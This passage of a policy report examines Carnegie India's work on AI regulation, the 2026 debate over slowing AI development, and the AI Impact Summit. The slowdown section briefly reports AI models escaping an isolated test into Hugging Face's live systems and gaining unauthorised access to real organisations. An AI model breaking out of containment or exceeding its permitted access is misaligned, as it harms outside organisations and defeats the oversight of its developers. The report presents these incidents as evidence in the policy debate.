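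For the United States, the argument is about money and influence. Microsoft and Google had together invested more than $30 billion in India in eight months, and American policy is to spread American AI abroad so that other countries rely less on China's. Chaudhuri warned that if India could not use the best models, its government would probably make it harder for American companies to sell there.

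That threat is limited because restrictions would also hurt Indian companies that depend on American models. The proposal is also vague about what India would promise in return. Chaudhuri noted that American officials worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. He did not specify how India would prevent this, who would vet Indian users or what would happen after a leak. He left those assurances to the negotiators.

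The Mythos episode also exposed the gap in Chaudhuri's 2024 plan. Britain had a body that could examine the model and tell ministers about its capabilities. Britain's alliance with the United States no doubt helped it get access, but expert testers made that access useful. Chaudhuri did not mention India's own safety institute in the corridor essay.

### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

Chaudhuri's contrast between India's practical interests and other countries' talk of superintelligence became harder to maintain in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, met in New Delhi that month and issued a declaration in which they called for safety, cooperation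 and access to AI but proposed no restraint on the most advanced systems.

Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, called this a missed opportunity. He argued that countries outside the leading laboratories will have to absorb the disruption those laboratories cause, and so deserve a say beforehand. He cited a series of recent failures as evidence. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

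Three cases in that many runs is a very low rate, but developers carry out a huge number of tests. The incidents are also strong evidence against the view that frontier risks concern only the countries that build the models. A model can break into the systems of an organisation that neither built it nor uses it, and a country that puts more of its farming, health care and payments online has more systems to attack.

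Mithun MK wanted India to press for a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the AI companies, and governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more tests or a halt. He added that American and Chinese companies must not be able to use a pause to protect their lead.

Other Indian commentators also wanted the government to act. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged it to use legislation to shape AI safety and set an example for emerging economies. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), which takes its title from the Indian principle of non-violence, argued that India cannot be "a bystander to superintelligence". Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, were more suspicious of the AI companies, whose leaders they thought might have self-serving motives, but they warned that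 dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) argued instead that the wider adoption of AI and its consequences are more urgent for India for now, because the country is not yet pushing the frontier. Amitabh Kant, a former head of NITI Aayog, had made a similar argument in July, before the debate began. According to Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*, he believes India can become an AI power without building the biggest models, by using AI in areas such as health, education and city planning.

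This reply makes a strong case for India's priorities, because India cannot slow down California laboratories on its own, and farmers and patients would lose benefits if the government held back useful tools in the meantime. But it does not address India's exposure to risks from AI developed abroad. A country can adopt AI quickly and still ask foreign developers to have their systems tested by outsiders and to report incidents promptly.

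In his corridor essay, Chaudhuri had already accepted part of the critics' case, since he wanted access to Mythos partly because Indian systems were vulnerable. Access would help Indian engineers find flaws before hackers do, but it would help less with a model that escapes from its developer's tests. If American companies want the Indian market as much as he believes, India could use that leverage to address this risk too, by making independent evaluation a condition of entry.

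### Raja Mohan and Mukherjee

C. Raja Mohan, the first director, does not appear to have published on AI while he ran the centre. He may have discussed it in his long-running newspaper columns on foreign affairs, but there is no clear statement of his views on AI and geopolitics to compare with Chaudhuri's. The centre itself took up the subject early. In the August 2016 Carnegie India paper *India and the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Vempati warned that AI would probably affect every one of Modi's flagship programmes within a few years.

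Anit Mukherjee became director two months before the slowdown debate and seems to have taken no public part in it. In his August essay on military reform, he urged the armed forces to work much more closely with technology and data firms and with universities. He also complained that start-ups with usable products face an "archaic, slow and process driven procurement system". The founders of AI projects had made much the same complaint at the Innovation Dialogue, but it does not concern AI safety or regulation.

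There seems to be no published statement by Mukherjee on AI from the December summit, his first as director. Press coverage focused on Jaishankar and the company executives.

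## The programme's studies of AI regulation and the AI Impact Summit

Two publications give the fullest picture of how the Technology and Society Program studies AI policy. One, from November 2024, covers regulation in India, and the other, from April 2026, covers the AI Impact Summit, which India had just hosted. People from the programme took part in both of the policy processes they wrote about.

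### Opinion on AI regulation in 2024

Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India’s Advance on AI Regulation*, asked whether India needed new rules for AI and what those rules should look like. They held public and closed-door discussions over several months. They also interviewed 17 senior officials, company executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, all anonymously. Anonymity probably made the officials franker. But they did not say how they chose the 17 or how many came from each group, so readers cannot tell how many people held the "common view" they describe across government, industry and civil society.

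The government had sent mixed signals about regulating AI. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, the electronics ministry published a plan for a Digital India Act that would regulate "high-risk AI systems". In March 2024 the government ordered companies to get its permission before deploying certain models, then withdrew the order after sharp criticism and issued a milder one. One official blamed another agency for the original order. A second official thought the ministry was "not doing enough" about AI's risks.

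None of the industry interviewees wanted a separate AI law. Most companies preferred to regulate themselves, with extra rules for high-risk uses. But one executive saw no need for any new rules, and Microsoft had called for laws on the most capable general-purpose models.

Most people in civil society, in which Mohanty and Sahu included academics and lawyers, also opposed a comprehensive law for the time being, but they trusted companies less. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established firms. Others wanted women and gig workers to have more say. An activist called for immediate action on the government's own use of AI, including facial recognition in public services. Lawyers disagreed over whether to apply existing laws or write a new one.

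All three groups accepted that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that some high-risk uses needed more than those laws. They disagreed about which risks were new, how far companies could regulate themselves, and when binding rules should start.

Many of the experts favoured co-regulation, in which the government approves or helps to write an industry's standards. Mohanty and Sahu advised against it until it had worked in other sectors, because the government had rejected several such proposals from online gaming companies and because existing bodies had conflicts of interest and too little money. They instead recommended self-regulation for at least six to twelve months, citing its success in digital advertising. Yet they seem to have held co-regulation to a stricter test than self-regulation, since some of their interviewees said the industry's recent attempt at guidelines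 for generative AI had failed.

Their economic case for light regulation has a similar weakness. They cited large forecasts of AI's benefits to India, including one that Google commissioned, and compared them with the estimated cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act, between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion. But most of AI's benefits would remain under some regulation. It would be more useful to know how much a particular rule reduces them, which nobody had estimated for India. They did acknowledge that delaying regulation also leads to a loss of rights and freedoms, which is hard to measure.

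### The roadmap and the government's guidelines

A year later, on 5 November 2025, the electronics ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which have no legal force. The table compares them with the seven recommendations in Mohanty and Sahu's roadmap.

| Roadmap, November 2024 | Guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Study AI's risks and benefits through reports from each sector's regulator and market studies | A national database of AI incidents, and research on future risks |
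| 2. Classify risks by evidence of harm, starting with five categories | A risk framework for India, starting with almost the same five categories plus national security |
| 3. Review existing laws and separate the gaps that need new rules from those that need only an amendment or nothing | A legal review, with changes to the Information Technology Act and possibly to copyright law |
| 4. Encourage voluntary commitments on testing, misinformation, privacy and security | Voluntary measures with incentives, some of which may later become mandatory |
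| 5. Give the government legal power to create new rights and duties when it finds a market failure | No such general power, but targeted amendments and, in the long term, new laws |
| 6. Let sector regulators lead, with the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat coordinating | Sector regulators lead, with a new AI Governance Group coordinating under the Principal Scientific Adviser |
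| 7. Consult a wider range of experts | A standing committee of experts to advise the new group |

The main proposal the drafting committee left out was the general power to act on market failures. This power would let ministers respond quickly, but it would also carry risks. In the March 2024 order, for example, officials imposed a permission requirement with immediate effect and then had to back down.

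The committee went further than the roadmap on liability, proposing that a company's responsibility should depend on its role, the level of risk and the care it had taken. It also favoured "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into software. Its example was the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system that shares personal data only with the person's permission. The committee acknowledged that using the system to train AI could make models perform worse and would do little about harm from a finished model. The ministry has since released a handbook on using it for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

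Neither document took up the activist's call to review facial recognition. The committee suggested training officials to buy and use AI responsibly, which is a much weaker safeguard.

### Mohanty's role and the question of influence

Mohanty helped to draft the guidelines. The government's announcement, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), lists him as a committee member and a non-resident fellow of NITI Aayog but does not mention Carnegie India, where he probably also held a post at the time. He was also an associate research fellow at a centre of IIT Madras, where the committee's chairman, Balaraman Ravindran, is a professor.

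Agreement between the two documents would not by itself show that the paper influenced policy, because a wide consensus could have led to similar guidelines without it. The government already favoured light regulation when Mohanty and Sahu interviewed its officials, and an official sub-committee had already written a draft report. The ministry published that draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions on it. The committee took its seven guiding principles from a panel of the Reserve Bank of India.

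The wording is better evidence of a link between the two documents. All six examples in Mohanty and Sahu's table of AI harms and the laws that cover them appear almost word for word in an annex to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which adds one on securities trading. In both tables, the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act is wrongly called the "Prevention" of Children from Sexual Offences Act. The committee also cited the paper and three other Carnegie India publications. It almost certainly used the paper, though Mohanty may simply have brought his own material with him.

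Borrowing examples is a modest kind of influence. It would be a clearer sign of influence if the government had adopted an unusual proposal, but the committee did not follow the roadmap on two of its more distinctive ideas, general legal powers and coordination from the Prime Minister's Office. The risk categories are the most likely to have lasting influence, because regulators could use them to decide which systems need stricter rules.

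### India moves towards an AI law

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". S. Krishnan of the electronics ministry said at the launch that the focus was on using existing legislation wherever possible. By July 2026 he was saying India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026).

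Others in government were moving in the same direction. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that a new official body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing in April to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies. This body may be a version of the coordinating group that the drafting committee had proposed, but the connection is unclear.

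On 8 October the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety, and said legislation alone would not be enough, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The paper was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

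Copyright policy has stalled too. A government committee was due to finish its second working paper on AI and copyright by February 2026, but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Mohanty and Sahu's survey is therefore now a record of opinion in 2024. Their advice on self-regulation was meant only for a limited time, so a turn to legislation in 2026 does not prove it wrong. Their treatment of advanced AI has held up less well. They listed existential threats from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, among the risks that did not yet need regulation, but two years later the government is rewriting its plans because of what the most advanced models can do.

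### From AI safety to AI impact

The drafting committee had also urged India to produce "tangible outcomes" as host of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Two months after the summit, six of the programme's scholars assessed the results in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Its six essays cover the summit process, AI safety, a library of AI projects, data centres, computing hardware and language.

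India's summit was the fourth in a series that first focused on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments and companies agreed that states should help test such models before release. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in 2025, participants gave more attention to sustainability, human rights and inclusion.

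Tejas Bharadwaj, who wrote the essay on safety, counted how often each declaration referred to "AI safety".

| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsements | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | India, China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States and Britain |
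| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None listed |

The move away from safety began in other countries. Soon after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States later turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The New Delhi declaration used the phrase "secure and trusted AI" instead.

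A word count is a crude measure, since a declaration can keep a policy without using the word for it. The companies' promises are easier to compare. In Seoul they agreed to explain how they would assess severe risks and when they would withhold a model. In New Delhi thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. These commitments are useful, but they address a different problem from the Seoul ones.

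### The essays on the summit's results

Singh and colleagues reported that the summit drew about 600,000 visitors, delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. Nidhi Singh, who wrote the opening essay, considered the declaration the summit's main diplomatic achievement. The United States, China, Russia and Britain endorsed it, which she took as proof that a developing country could set the terms of a major discussion on technology.

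The summit showed that India could bring rivals together. But the declaration is voluntary, and the United States said in its statement at the summit that it strongly opposed any global system for governing AI. Governments can easily sign a text that requires little of them, so a harder test will be whether the declaration leads them to change a policy or fund a programme.

The other results were also voluntary. Twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed a charter on wider access to AI resources, and one working group agreed on principles for using energy and water efficiently. Another created the Global AI Impact Commons, a public library of AI projects that have worked.

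The library is meant to help governments copy projects that have succeeded elsewhere. Each entry describes a project's results, partners and costs in a standard format. One example is Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courts that needs few resources and suits countries with a similar legal system. Its developers are now trying it in Africa. Shruti Mittal and Singh thought the library could be valuable but warned that it would decay without permanent staff and funding. They also wanted it to include failed projects, which would make it much more useful because successes alone don't show how often a method fails.

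Carnegie India had a stake in this judgement because it had advised the working group that created the library and contributed to the library, as Mittal and Singh disclosed in a footnote. Their criticisms are sensible, but an outside reviewer would be better placed to say whether the project was worth creating.

The essay on data centres is the most critical. Around the summit, Reliance Industries and Adani Enterprises alone pledged $210 billion of investment over up to nine years. Adarsh Ranjan pointed out that India's data centres are concentrated in cities that are already short of water, and that developers can build them without a full environmental assessment. He expected data centres' share of India's electricity use to rise from under 1 percent to about 3 percent by 2030, and wanted binding conditions on water and energy before construction goes much further. Google and TCS, which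 also had new projects, fund the programme, so the essay is some evidence that its scholars can criticise their donors' industry.

Ranjan's water figures need checking, however. He estimated that data centres use 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt of capacity. At that rate, India's 1,500 megawatts in 2025 would have used about 38 billion litres, but he gave a total of 150 billion. The larger figure may include water used to generate the electricity, though he did not explain the difference. His case for regulation does not depend on the exact total, because shortages are local.

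Konark Bhandari was sceptical of attempts to build every part of the AI supply chain at home. He thought India should find a part that other countries need and use it as leverage. One option was packaging and testing central processors, the general-purpose chips that data centres use alongside specialised AI chips. Bhandari noted that this is easier than making the most advanced AI chips. That makes it a realistic way into the industry but gives India less leverage, because other countries can do the same work.

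Charukeshi Bhatt welcomed the companies' promise on languages but thought it started too late in the process. A model trained mostly on official documents may give a farmer fluent answers that get local terms wrong. She proposed paying native speakers to record and check everyday language, and setting up local centres where they could work with teachers and other specialists. This would cost more than collecting text from the internet, but many of the languages that most need help have little text online.

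### What the summit gained and lost

Bharadwaj thought the discussion had "matured" from existential threats to making AI secure and trustworthy. The benefits were that many more countries took part and the public's reasons for trusting AI received more attention. He also noted that India had not abandoned safety, since the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of testing tools for developing countries.

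The essays cover what was lost in much less detail. Bharadwaj came closest to discussing it when he looked ahead to the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. He suggested an international scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to test AI models independently. He argued that testing is expensive and mostly confined to large companies and a few state institutes. The proposal is good, and it addresses a gap the New Delhi summit left, since most countries still have no independent way to check a powerful model.

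That gap soon became more serious. Singh and colleagues published their essays on 30 April, three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but did not discuss it. They may have finished them before the announcement. OpenAI had signed the New Delhi commitments, but they did not require it to report an incident such as its models' escape from a test, or to let outsiders investigate.

Mithun MK criticised the BRICS declaration for proposing no restraint on the most advanced systems. This criticism is harsher than anything in the essays, and it also applies to New Delhi. Singh's best answer is that earlier summits had neglected countries whose main problem was getting useful AI at all. Governments could have corrected that failing without dropping safety commitments. For example, a summit could ask companies both to test their models in more languages and to report dangerous failures.

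### The programme's work since July 2026

There is no clear sign yet that the programme's subjects have changed under Anit Mukherjee. In early August, Carnegie India's website recommended five newer pieces beneath the paper by Mohanty and Sahu. These covered undersea cables, AI in outer space, relations with China, India's BRICS presidency and the semiconductor industry. Only the commentary on outer space, which Bharadwaj wrote with Almudena Azcárate Ortega, was mainly about AI. It discusses space security and the lack of international rules.

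That selection leans towards security, which probably reflects the existing staff's interests more than the new director's. Bharadwaj and Bhatt had already written about autonomous weapons, and Bhandari about semiconductors. Security is also Mukherjee's field, but he had been director for only about a month.
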